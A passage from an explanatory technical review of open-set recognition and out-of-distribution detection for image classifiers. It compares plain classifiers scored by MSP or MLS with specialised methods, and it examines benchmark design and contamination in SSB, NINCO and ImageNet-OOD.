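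Those 1.7 points affect how the plain classifier compares with specialised methods. With MSP, the retrained classifier was worse than the better of the two published leaders on five of the six benchmarks, and on CIFAR-10 it was almost five points behind OpenHybrid. With MLS, it beat both on four benchmarks. So the result in the paper's title depends on a good scoring rule as well as a good classifier, although changing the scoring rule requires no retraining.

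Retraining also improved ARPL + CS by 1.6 points on average, leaving it 0.03 points behind the plain classifier with MLS. Each led on three benchmarks, never by more than 0.5 points. On TinyImageNet, ARPL + CS took 7.5 hours to train for each choice of classes, while the plain classifier took 2.5. The comparison looks fair to ARPL + CS, because Vaze and colleagues tuned its augmentation and smoothing separately and changed its batch size and learning rate where that helped.

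OSRCI's published figures were higher than those of the published baseline on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.4 points. Retraining raised its score by 17.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on TinyImageNet, but it then scored lower than the retrained MSP classifier on every benchmark, by 20 points on TinyImageNet. Vaze and colleagues improved only the last of OSRCI's several stages, in which a classifier trains on the generated images. A better image generator might have closed some of the gap.

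The improved recipe sometimes lowered AUROC. On handwritten digits, ARPL + CS lost 0.5 points and OSRCI lost 0.3, and on house numbers OSRCI lost 1.1. The published ARPL + CS result on digits, 99.7%, therefore stayed ahead of the retrained plain classifier's 99.3%. With scores this close to 100%, the difference has little practical importance.

OpenHybrid is the main unresolved case. Its published 95.0% on CIFAR-10 remained the highest figure in the comparison, 1.4 points above the plain classifier with MLS. When Vaze and colleagues trained it in their own setting, it performed much worse than its reported results, so the comparison has no retrained OpenHybrid. They attributed the gap to OpenHybrid's original training, which used 10,000 epochs and batches of 1,024 images, compared with 600 epochs and batches of 128 in their own runs. The experiment can't show whether OpenHybrid is a better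 method that needs far more computation or whether the plain classifier would also improve with 10,000 epochs.

### Newer methods against the retrained baseline

A paper that proposes a new OSR method after 2021 should report closed-set accuracy alongside AUROC, so that readers can see whether the method does more than improve the classifier. Sun and Dong collected both figures for many methods published up to 2023, copying them from the original papers or from later papers that cited them. The networks and training differ between methods, so the collection cannot isolate the effect of any one method, but it can still help identify methods that reject unknown classes much better than their accuracy would suggest.

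Of the listed methods, 24 have both accuracy and AUROC figures on TinyImageNet, and the correlation between the two is about 0.80. It falls to 0.67 without the three transformer-based methods, which are at the top on both measures. Some notable entries are below, with the retrained plain classifier of Vaze and colleagues for comparison.

| Method | Network | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained plain classifier, MLS | Small convolutional | 84.2 | 83.0 |
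| PMAL | Wide ResNet | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| OpenHybrid | Small convolutional | 63.2 | 79.3 |
| ConOSR | Small convolutional | 66.1 | 80.9 |
| OPG | Small convolutional | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| OpenGAN | ResNet | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| MoEP-AE | Transformer | 96.5 | 95.2 |

PMAL, which represents each known class by several prototypes, has almost the same accuracy and AUROC as the retrained plain classifier. The 2021 claim predicts this. PMAL's mean AUROC over the six benchmarks is 94.9%, 0.4 points higher than the plain classifier's, and it uses a larger network.

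OpenHybrid is a harder case for the claim. Its accuracy is close to the plain classifier's 64.3% at 100 epochs, but its AUROC is almost ten points higher. If the two figures are comparable, the density model that OpenHybrid fits to its features helps rejection in a way that closed-set accuracy does not measure. ConOSR, which trains the network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart, suggests the same. Its AUROC is 0.2 to 2.0 points higher than the retrained plain classifier's on five of the six benchmarks and 2.1 points lower on TinyImageNet. Its mean AUROC is 94.9%, again about 0.3 points higher.

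The larger leads are harder to interpret. OPG is 5 points ahead of the plain classifier on TinyImageNet, even though its accuracy is 12 points lower, but it is 8 points behind on house numbers and 10 behind on CIFAR-10, so its advantage is not general. OpenGAN is nearly 8 points ahead on TinyImageNet, but it uses real outlier images both in training and to choose the final model. The methods in the 2021 comparison used no such images, so Vaze and colleagues left OpenGAN out.

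MoEP-AE fits a flexible probability distribution to the features of each known class. It is about 12 points ahead of the plain classifier on both measures, but it also uses a much stronger network. Showing that the distribution helps would require a comparison with the same transformer using ordinary training and a simple score. Sun and Dong cite Azizmalayeri and Rohban's finding that a vision transformer with plain softmax probabilities already outperformed other OSR methods. Any pretraining could also have included the unknown classes, since TinyImageNet's classes all come from ImageNet.

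### Evaluations that train every method alike

Evaluations by people who did not propose any of the competing methods avoid some of these problems. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) reimplemented 35 methods from OSR, OOD detection and neighbouring fields in one code library, and concluded that scoring rules applied to an already trained classifier are generally no worse than methods that need special training. This agrees with the 2021 result and covers a wider range of methods, though many of the tests mix semantic and covariate shift.

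Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, repeated the plain-classifier half of the 2021 comparison with a different network, a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs. On TinyImageNet, it had 83.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 79.8% with MSP and 81.3% with MLS. Even the MSP figure is 22 points above the old baseline and slightly above the published results of ARPL + CS and OpenHybrid. On CIFAR+50, however, the ResNet-18 had 96.8% accuracy but an AUROC of only 91.8% with MLS, compared with 96.5% for the retrained small network and 95.1% for the published ARPL + CS. A very accurate plain classifier can therefore still do worse than a specialised method, depending on the network and training recipe. Vaze is an author of both papers, so this is not a fully independent check.

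The most informative comparison is by Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs with three training methods, using the same optimiser and learning rate for 120 epochs each, and applied five scoring methods to every network. The plain method trains only on known classes. The other two also train on "negative" images, which are real photographs from classes that are neither known classes nor the unknown classes of the test. One puts all the negatives in an additional "garbage" class. The other, the entropic open-set loss of Dhamija and colleagues, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives a negative image.

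Besides MSP and MLS, the scoring methods are OpenMax, the Extreme Value Machine (EVM) and PROSER. EVM models the distances between images of different known classes and estimates how likely a new image is to fall within each class. PROSER fine-tunes the network with extra "unknown" outputs, using artificial negatives made by blending the internal features of images from two known classes. Bisgin and colleagues wrote their own version of PROSER.

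The networks were evaluated on three tests. In the first, the known classes are dog breeds, and the unknown images show unrelated things such as devices, vehicles and food. In the second, the known classes are some of the hunting dogs, and the unknown images show other four-legged animals. In the third, the known and unknown classes come from the same broad groups, which makes them hard to tell apart. The table gives AUROC for some of the 15 combinations.

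| Training | Score | Dogs against objects | Hunting dogs against other animals | Similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | MSP | 88.1 | 77.3 | 80.1 |
| Plain | MLS | 96.9 | 85.2 | 83.6 |
| Plain | OpenMax | 92.0 | 75.9 | 81.0 |
| Plain | EVM | 91.6 | 82.0 | 81.5 |
| Plain | PROSER | 88.0 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| Garbage class | MLS | 96.8 | 82.1 | 84.9 |
| Entropic loss | MSP | 96.6 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
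| Entropic loss | MLS | 97.9 | 82.9 | 83.4 |

MLS had the highest AUROC in every test. Among the networks trained without negative images, it beat the best specialised alternative by 4.9, 3.2 and 2.1 points. Training on negative images helped surprisingly little. The best network trained with them was 1.0 point ahead of plain training with MLS in the first test and 1.3 points ahead in the third, but 2.2 points behind in the second. This is a strong result for plain training with MLS, which uses no extra data and has no settings to tune. OpenMax, EVM and PROSER have settings that Bisgin and colleagues chose using known and negative images.

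Accuracy explains little of the remaining differences. In the third test, the entropic loss lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 76.3% but still raised the AUROC of MSP by 3.3 points. That gain disappeared with MLS. Training with negatives and switching to logits seem to correct some of the same weakness in MSP, and neither does so by making the classifier more accurate.

These networks were not especially accurate, reaching 64% to 78% on the known classes. Bisgin and colleagues trained every method equally, but they did not use a strong recipe like the one Vaze and colleagues built for TinyImageNet. Their evaluation is therefore a good test of whether specialised methods beat a plain one under equal conditions, but it shows little about how much a better recipe would improve either.

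Bisgin and colleagues also "vigorously discourage" the use of AUROC for judging open-set systems. They measured the correct classification rate, the share of known images accepted and correctly labelled, at fixed false positive rates. In the first test, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, this share was 14.2% for the plain network with MLS, 27.9% for the same network with OpenMax, and 36.2% for OpenMax on a network trained with the entropic loss. At a false positive rate of 1%, the three figures were 50.3%, 55.4% and 58.6%. MLS had the highest AUROC but was the worst of the three for someone who needs to reject nearly every unknown image.

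AUROC does not show this because it covers all thresholds, including those that accept half of the unknown images. Few systems would use such a threshold. The figures at a false positive rate of 0.1% are less stable, since they depend on the few unknown images with the highest scores, but the order was the same at 1%.

A similar problem affects OSCR when researchers report it as a single area. With some scores, many unknown images receive the maximum value to within the computer's precision, so no threshold can bring the false positive rate near zero. The OSCR curve then stops before the left edge of the graph, and its width differs between methods. Bisgin and colleagues argue that such areas are not comparable, and they name Vaze and colleagues among those who report an area without explaining how they computed it. The OSCR figures in the TinyImageNet table above are open to this objection.

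In the third test, where the unknown classes resemble the known ones, the specialised methods helped less. At a false positive rate of 1%, the plain network with MLS labelled 21.1% of known images correctly, and the best combination, the entropic loss with MSP, reached 29.4%. At 10%, the plain network did slightly better with MSP (54.0%) than with MLS (51.9%), and the best combination reached 57.4%. Bisgin and colleagues concluded that, for similar classes, no method gave a reasonable improvement over a threshold on ordinary softmax probabilities.

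## The Semantic Shift Benchmark and later checks on such tests

How well a classifier rejects unknown classes depends heavily on which ones it meets. In the standard benchmarks, researchers picked the unknown classes at random. Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to control this choice, using graded sets of unknown classes. One part uses ImageNet, and the other three use photographs of birds, cars and aircraft. Researchers later found that many of the "unknown" images in the ImageNet part show known classes, which complicates its results.

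### What counts as a new class

Vaze and colleagues objected that the old benchmarks are small and never define what a class is. They illustrated the second problem with a classifier that is trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats, then shown photographs of a poodle and a Sphynx cat. The classifier should reject both if the classes are breeds, but label both if the classes are dogs and cats. The training photographs fit either definition, so neither response is wrong.

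The standard benchmarks have the same ambiguity. In CIFAR+10, a network might train on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks and then have to reject bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. It could reject the bee because it is not one of the four vehicles, or because close-up photographs of insects have different colours and backgrounds from photographs of vehicles. A high AUROC does not show which reason applies. A bicycle is also a vehicle, so a network that had learned "vehicle" might accept it.

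In a fine-grained dataset, every class is a variety of one thing, such as a bird species. A network that has learned to separate 100 species has had plenty of evidence that bill shape and plumage distinguish classes, while pose, lighting and background do not. It therefore has a fair chance of learning what defines a class, which a network cannot learn from four kinds of vehicle. The test is narrower, however, because all the unknown images in the bird part of SSB are birds. It does not measure how the classifier would handle a fish.

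### Openness

Openness, which Scheirer and colleagues introduced in 2013, was the usual measure of how difficult an OSR test was. It depends only on the ratio of known to unknown classes. A test with 100 known bird species therefore has the same openness whether the 100 unknown classes are other bird species or kinds of kitchen utensil, although the utensils are easier to reject.

Vaze and colleagues tested how much openness matters on ImageNet by drawing unknown classes at random, first 1,000 and then 10,000, nearly all the classes available. The tenfold increase lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Replacing Easy classes with the same number of Hard ones lowered it by 5 to 6 points.

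The small effect of openness follows from how AUROC works. Suppose a test has $U$ unknown classes with equally many images, and let $A_u$ be the AUROC when class $u$ is the only unknown one. The overall figure is the average

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U} A_u$$

Drawing more unknown classes from the same pool adds both easy and hard ones, so the result stays the same on average. Choosing unknown classes that resemble the known ones lowers the average because their $A_u$ values are low. Openness can still matter when a researcher changes the number of known classes, but that also changes the classifier.

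### How the four parts work

The ImageNet part of the benchmark uses the usual 1,000 classes as known classes and draws its unknown classes from a processed version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 categories. ImageNet arranges its categories in a tree, where elephant sits under placental, mammal, vertebrate and animal. The distance between two classes is the length of the path between them in the tree. Vaze and colleagues sorted the candidate classes by their total distance to the 1,000 known classes, then chose 1,000 nearby classes for the Hard set and 1,000 distant ones for the Easy set.

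The total distance is a crude measure of how closely a candidate resembles the known classes. Suppose one candidate is 2 steps from one known class and 20 steps from each of the other 999, while another is 18 steps from each of the 1,000. Their totals are 19,982 and 18,000, so the second counts as harder, even though the first closely resembles one known class.

The total also doesn't show when a candidate is a kind of known class. Lorikeets are a known class, and the rainbow lorikeet is a type of lorikeet. If it is one step below "lorikeet" in the tree, every path from it to a known class passes through "lorikeet" and is one step longer than the path from there. Its total is therefore exactly 1,000 higher than that of "lorikeet", which places it further from the known classes even though it belongs to one of them.

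The bird part uses CUB, a set of photographs of 200 species with labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues listed how often each attribute occurs in each species. If $m_i$ is the list for species $i$, the similarity of two species is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{m_i \cdot m_j}{\lVert m_i \rVert \, \lVert m_j \rVert}$$

This is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when the species share no attributes. In an invented example with three attributes (yellow breast, black throat, hooked bill), the hooded warbler has the list (0.9, 0.8, 0), Wilson's warbler (0.9, 0.1, 0) and a mostly black species (0, 0.9, 0.2). The hooded warbler's similarity is 0.82 to Wilson's warbler and 0.65 to the black species. Only the higher figure counts, because the difficulty of an unknown species depends on its closest match among the known ones. This is a better rule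 than the ImageNet total, since one close match is enough to cause confusion.

Vaze and colleagues also chose the known species to make the test hard. They drew a million random sets of 100 known species and kept the one whose remaining species were the most difficult. There are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 100 species from 200, so a harder set almost certainly exists.

Stanford Cars has no attribute labels of this kind, but its class names give the make, model, type and year, as in "Aston Martin V8 Vantage Convertible 2012". An Easy unknown class shares only its make with a known class. A Medium one shares the make and model but has a different type, for example a coupé instead of a convertible. A Hard one differs only in the year. The Medium and Hard classes were about equally similar to the known ones, so Vaze and colleagues merged them. They call Stanford Cars the most difficult of the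 datasets to grade, because differences in name don't always match differences in appearance. Two model years may look nearly identical, or the manufacturer may have redesigned the car between them.

FGVC-Aircraft labels each photograph with a manufacturer, a family and a variant, such as Airbus, A330 and A330-200, and the variants are the classes. If the A330-200 is known, the A330-300 is a Hard unknown class because it belongs to the same family. A Medium class shares a manufacturer but not a family with known classes, and an Easy class shares neither.

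The table gives the number of classes in each set, with the number of test images in brackets.

| Dataset | Known | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 100 (2,884) | 32 (915) | 34 (1,004) | 34 (991) |
| Stanford Cars | 98 (3,948) | 76 (3,170) | | 22 (923) |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 (1,668) | 20 (667) | 17 (565) | 13 (433) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 (50,000) | 1,000 (50,000) | | 1,000 (50,000) |

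Networks for fine-grained datasets usually start from ImageNet pretraining, but ImageNet includes some of the same classes. A network could therefore have learned an "unknown" bird before the test began, the same problem that spoiled the vision transformer results above. Vaze and colleagues instead started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, using self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. The network had probably seen cars in street scenes, but it had not been taught to tell car models apart.

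### Results for MLS and ARPL+

Vaze and colleagues compared the plain classifier, scored by MLS, with ARPL+ (ARPL with the improved training recipe). They left out the version with generated confusing samples because it needed too much memory. Training that version on the fine-grained datasets for a week across four large graphics cards gave slightly worse results than ARPL+. The table merges Medium and Hard into one Hard set.

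| Known classes | Method | Accuracy | AUROC, Easy | AUROC, Hard | OSCR, Easy | OSCR, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ARPL+ | 85.9 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 69.6 |
| CUB | MLS | 86.2 | 88.3 | 79.3 | 79.8 | 73.1 |
| Stanford Cars | ARPL+ | 96.9 | 94.8 | 83.6 | 92.8 | 82.3 |
| Stanford Cars | MLS | 97.1 | 94.0 | 82.2 | 92.2 | 81.1 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | ARPL+ | 91.5 | 87.0 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 74.9 |
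| FGVC-Aircraft | MLS | 91.7 | 90.7 | 82.3 | 86.8 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet | ARPL+ | 78.2 | 79.3 | 74.0 | 66.3 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet | MLS | 78.8 | 78.7 | 72.8 | 67.0 | 63.4 |

Vaze and colleagues loosely call the difference between the methods negligible. The plain classifier was 3.7 to 4.8 points of AUROC ahead on birds and aircraft, and ARPL+ was 0.6 to 1.4 points ahead on cars and ImageNet. For someone deciding whether to use a specialised method, this still favours the 2021 claim, because ARPL+ takes more effort and its gains are smaller than its losses.

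The same figures are evidence against the idea that accuracy determines rejection. On CUB, the two methods differ by 0.3 points in accuracy and by 4.8 points in AUROC on Easy classes. In the TinyImageNet retraining, each point of accuracy mostly came with about half a point of AUROC, so 0.3 points of accuracy should come with less than 0.2 points of AUROC. On cars and ImageNet, the method with the lower accuracy has the higher AUROC. Chance could reverse these small differences in accuracy, but the AUROC gaps on CUB and FGVC-Aircraft are too large to come from accuracy, so something else about the training or the score must be responsible.

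OSCR, which combines the two measures, does not show the reversal on ImageNet. The plain classifier has a higher OSCR than ARPL+ on both sets despite its lower AUROC, because OSCR also rewards correct labels. ARPL+ may also be at a disadvantage on ImageNet, where it consisted of fine-tuning an already trained classifier for 10 epochs.

AUROC varied far more with the choice of unknown classes than with the method. From Easy to Hard, the plain classifier's AUROC fell by 9.0 points on birds, 11.8 on cars, 8.4 on aircraft and 5.9 on ImageNet, while its closed-set accuracy, which doesn't depend on the unknown classes, stayed the same. Accuracy can help to rank two classifiers on the same test, but predicting either one's AUROC also requires specifying the unknown classes. The car classifier labelled 97.1% of known images correctly, 5.4 points more than the aircraft classifier, yet its AUROC on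 Hard classes was 0.1 points lower.

AUROC also makes the hardest sets look easier than they would be in practice. Vaze and colleagues reported average precision too, which here is the share of rejected images that are really unknown, averaged over thresholds. Random guessing would score about the share of unknown images in the test, which is 20.6% (433 of 2,101) for the 13 hardest aircraft classes. The plain classifier scored 39.6% and ARPL+ scored 34.4%. Both are clearly better than guessing, but most of the aircraft they rejected would have been known ones.

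### Gaussian noise and CIFAR-10

Vaze and colleagues gave one experiment as evidence that detecting new classes and detecting odd-looking images are different problems. They trained classifiers on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested them on three kinds of unknown image: Gaussian noise (random pixel values), house numbers from another dataset, and CIFAR-10 photographs, which are similar in style to the training images but show different classes. A person would find the noise easiest to reject.

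The table gives AUROC. The stronger network is a classifier that other researchers had already trained on CIFAR-100. Outlier Exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for each photograph in a large extra collection.

| Unknown images | ARPL + CS | ResNet-50, MLS | Stronger network, MLS | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 67.6 | 73.5 | 78.9 | 95.7 |
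| House numbers | 77.9 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 75.7 |

All three classifiers trained without extra data were 4 to 5 points worse at rejecting noise than at rejecting CIFAR-10 photographs. Outlier Exposure had the opposite pattern, and was 22 points better than the ResNet-50 on noise but 2 points worse on CIFAR-10. Vaze and colleagues call the finding "peculiar" and conclude that OOD detection and OSR may have different and "possibly orthogonal" solutions, so progress on one need not help the other.

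The contrast with Outlier Exposure supports this, though the Outlier Exposure figures come from its own paper and a different network. The comparison between the two plain classifiers is evidence against it. The stronger network was better by 5.4 points on noise, 5.6 on house numbers and 5.5 on CIFAR-10. Whatever made it a better classifier helped about equally on all three, which would be unlikely if the problems were unrelated.

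MLS also did well on ordinary OOD tests. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, MLS on a well-trained network averaged 95.1% over six other datasets, against 90.9% for the published MSP baseline and 94.1% for the best competitor. With CIFAR-100 it averaged 80.8%, behind a Mahalanobis distance detector at 84.1%. The competing figures come from other papers, so better training may account for part of the lead on CIFAR-10.

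### Known classes among the unknown images

SSB's ImageNet part takes its unknown classes from categories whose names are not among the 1,000 known ones, but this does not ensure that the images show something unknown. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each popular test for ImageNet classifiers, including SSB, and counted those that contain an object from a known class.

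They found two kinds of contamination. In the first, the supposedly unknown class is a known class under another name or a subtype of one, as with the rainbow lorikeet. In the second, the class really is unknown, but a known object also appears in the picture. Photographs of table knives, for example, often include a plate, which is a known class. The table gives the total share of contamination for some of the tests.

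| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (a selection of 50 scene types) | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, Easy | 53.4% |
| SSB, Hard | 41.6% |
| Benchmark of Galil and colleagues | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With samples of 400, the margin of error for the SSB figures is about 5 points either way, so the Easy set does seem to be the more contaminated of the two. This is surprising because its classes are supposed to be the furthest from the known ones. The summed tree distance may be part of the reason, since it grows as classes become more specific and does not exclude subtypes of known classes.

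Contamination puts a ceiling on the score of a good detector. Let $c$ be the share of contaminated images, and suppose an ideal detector treats them exactly like other known-class images while scoring everything else lower. A known image then always beats a truly unknown one and beats a contaminated one half the time, so

$$\text{AUROC} = (1 - c) \times 1 + c \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

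By this calculation, the ideal detector would score 79.2% on SSB-Hard and 73.3% on SSB-Easy. The real ResNet-50 with MLS scored higher than that on the Easy set, at 78.7%. This is possible only if it gave low scores to many images that contain known objects, perhaps because the objects are small, partly hidden or in the background. A network that recognised more of these objects would score lower on the benchmark.

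Bitterwolf and colleagues give examples of this penalty. In a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it, a strong vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, a known class, and the test counted this as an error. A ResNet-50, the weaker classifier, mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey but with low confidence, and the test counted this as a correct rejection.

Whether the mark is unfair depends on what the system is for. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as unknown only if no known class appears in it, even in the background. Someone cataloguing wildlife might reasonably want the flying fox flagged as new even if there are oranges in the picture. Counting the rainbow lorikeet as unknown is a plain mistake, because it is a lorikeet under any definition. The percentages combine both kinds of case, so they overstate the number of plain mistakes for anyone who cares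 only about the main subject.

Contamination may help explain why accuracy correlated less with AUROC on SSB-Easy (0.63) than on SSB-Hard (0.88), because it penalises strong classifiers more often on Easy. Contamination may also help explain why accuracy stopped predicting rejection at the hardest levels of the benchmark by Galil and colleagues. Those levels contain the classes that each model labelled most confidently, and some of the labels were probably right. For example, the set includes "orange tree", although "orange" is a known class.

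The ImageNet result in which ARPL+ beats the more accurate plain classifier is also less informative than it looks, because ARPL+ leads by 0.6 points on Easy and 1.2 on Hard, and roughly half of the images in each comparison are in doubt. This inspection did not cover the bird, car and aircraft parts. Incidental contamination should matter less there, since a photograph of one aircraft variant rarely has another known variant in the background.

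### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that no automatic filter can produce a test that is both hard and clean. In the tree, for example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, but most of its pictures show German shepherds, a known class. So they built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) by hand as a replacement. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Thirty-five of the classes come from the Species dataset, and the rest come from collections of food, scenes, household objects and web photographs.

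They inspected every image themselves, with a vision transformer's five best guesses on screen as a reminder of which known classes to look for. They removed any image that clearly or possibly showed a known object. They also interpreted the known classes broadly. For example, the formal definition of the "orangutan" class names only the Bornean species, but they did not treat the Sumatran orangutan as unknown, because a reasonable person would call it an orangutan.

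Bitterwolf and colleagues found that removing contaminated images from the Species dataset lowered a vision transformer's FPR@95, its error rate on unknown images, by 25.6 points with MSP and 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance. Before the cleaning, more than 85% of a strong detector's apparent errors on that dataset were images that contained a known object.

They tested 26 networks on NINCO with up to eleven detectors each. The table gives the FPR@95 (lower is better), averaged over the 64 classes, for networks trained only on the known classes and for matching ones pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The last column gives each network's lowest figure across all the detectors tested with it.

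| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy | MSP | MLS | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 80.4 | 72.4 | 74.3 | 62.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 84.4 | 64.7 | 71.5 | 58.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.3 | 47.2 | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| ViT-B | None | 81.1 | 69.5 | 67.7 | 57.1 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.0 | 51.9 | 37.8 | 27.5 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that with MSP, the error rate falls roughly linearly as accuracy rises, so the 2021 trend holds on clean images. They report that the trend disappears with each network's best detector, and that networks trained only on the known classes then perform at about the same level. Their published figures suggest that the trend weakens rather than disappears. Across the 12 networks trained only on the known classes, the correlation between accuracy and error rate is −0.80 with MSP and −0.56 with the best detector. Twelve networks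 are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but accuracy is evidently a better predictor of performance with MSP, the simplest score, than with the best detector.

Results on NINCO give less support to MLS, which was partly responsible for the plain classifier's success in 2021. MLS had a higher error rate than MSP on eight of the 12 networks without pretraining, a lower rate on three and the same rate on one. MLS beat MSP on all nine networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The advantage of logits therefore depends on the network, and MSP may be the better choice for a researcher who uses the 2021 recipe with a different architecture.

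Pretraining also helped beyond what accuracy would predict. BiT-M, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, had an accuracy of just 82.3%, but with its best detector it accepted only 40.7% of the unknown images. Every network without pretraining accepted at least 53.7%, even those with 85% accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether familiarity with the test classes explained the benefit by separating the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K from those that don't. The benefit of pretraining was not substantially different between the two groups, so richer features are a better explanation here, although the groups also differed in difficulty for some networks without pretraining.

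Even the best combination, the pretrained ViT with Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, often classifying them as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A similar network trained on all the ImageNet-21K classes, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of the same seal photographs correctly, so the images contain enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions.

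Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 simple synthetic tests, such as plain black, white or grey images, which a camera fault could produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Three of the detectors that did best on natural photographs, including Mahalanobis distance, failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. With the ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image. This extends the Gaussian-noise finding to a much larger set of detectors.

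The 2023 update of OpenOOD uses both NINCO and SSB-Hard as its "near" unknown sets for ImageNet classifiers, alongside more distant sets such as Textures. Averaging a detector's results over the two near sets mixes a clean test with a contaminated one, so the separate figures are more useful.

### ImageNet-OOD and the gains of newer detectors

A test can mislead through contamination, but also if the unknown images differ from the known ones in style as well as class, because a detector can then separate them by style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test intended to avoid both problems. Its 31,807 images, in 637 classes, all come from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as the known images. NINCO, by contrast, takes most of its images from other sources.

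Yang and colleagues removed the known classes and everything above or below them in the tree. They also removed every living thing, because the categories for organisms are inconsistent. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree does not place it above the cattle class. Finally, they widened each known class to the most general category that still separates it from the others, and excluded everything inside it. They did this because a network trained on dogs and vehicles might have learned "animal" and "vehicle", and a cat would then fall within a category it had learned.

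They then compared the remaining candidates with their neighbours in the tree by eye, which took 20 hours, and spent another 6 hours removing mislabelled images. The comparison by eye caught pairs that no tree would reveal. For example, "aqualung" and "scuba diver" are far apart as concepts, but nearly every picture of either shows a diver wearing an aqualung. Yang and colleagues took their examples of flawed tests from ImageNet-O, Species and the benchmark of Galil and colleagues, not SSB, but SSB's ImageNet part draws on the same pool of categories.

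ImageNet-OOD is a clean test of new objects, with no animals or plants. NINCO is also clean, but most of its classes are species. Neither contains the fine distinctions between cars or aircraft found in SSB.

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and averaged the AUROC over the networks. The table shows six of the detectors. Max-Cosine uses the direction of the feature vector but not its length. ViM combines the logits with information from the features, and ASH-B alters the features before computing a score. OpenImage-O is an older test with few contaminated images, but its photographs come from a different source. In the last column, the known images are sketches of known classes instead of photographs.

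| Score | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| MLS | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |

On OpenImage-O, newer detectors beat MSP by up to 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest gain from any of the nine detectors was 0.9 points, and ASH-B, which did best on OpenImage-O, was slightly worse than MSP. The gain from MLS shrank from 3.3 points to 0.7. These results support the 2021 position that elaborate scores add little for detecting new classes, and extend it to MLS. However, they cover only convolutional networks without extra pretraining, and the NINCO results suggest that more elaborate scores can help a pretrained transformer a great deal.

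In the last column, every detector has an AUROC below 50%, which means that it usually scores a sketch of a known class as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP does this least often. In the warbler example, this would mean rejecting the sketch of the Wilson's warbler instead of the photograph of the hooded warbler.

Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so a sound detector should score at chance on any comparison. The detectors scored at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they scored blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. The Gaussian-noise result might come partly from how convolutional networks respond to noise before training. If so, it is weaker evidence about what classifiers learn about new classes.

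The bias can lead detectors to reject correctly labelled images of known classes. Yang and colleagues measured this by setting each detector's threshold to reject 75% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. At that threshold, MSP rejected 18.0% of the correctly labelled images among ordinary ImageNet photographs, and MLS rejected 17.8%. On ImageNet-R, which has paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of known classes, MSP rejected 41.9% and MLS 58.7%.

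## Experiments in which accuracy and rejection move apart

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50s trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which removes the differences in size, architecture and pretraining data that complicate comparisons between unrelated networks. Using a single architecture also avoids differences between architectures in the typical size and spread of internal features, which many detectors rely on. The networks differ only in their training recipes, none of which aimed to improve rejection.

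One network is the standard ResNet-50. Fifteen were adversarially trained at different strengths, starting from zero. 22 were trained with various augmentations, and seven learned their features mainly by comparing images with one another (contrastive learning). Ten used recipes that combine many techniques to raise accuracy, and one kept its spatial filters at their random starting values.

Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on every network. Where a detector had adjustable settings, they chose them afresh for each network, using a validation set of known and unknown images. The eight test sets fall into four groups:

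- near: SSB-Hard and NINCO
- far: iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O
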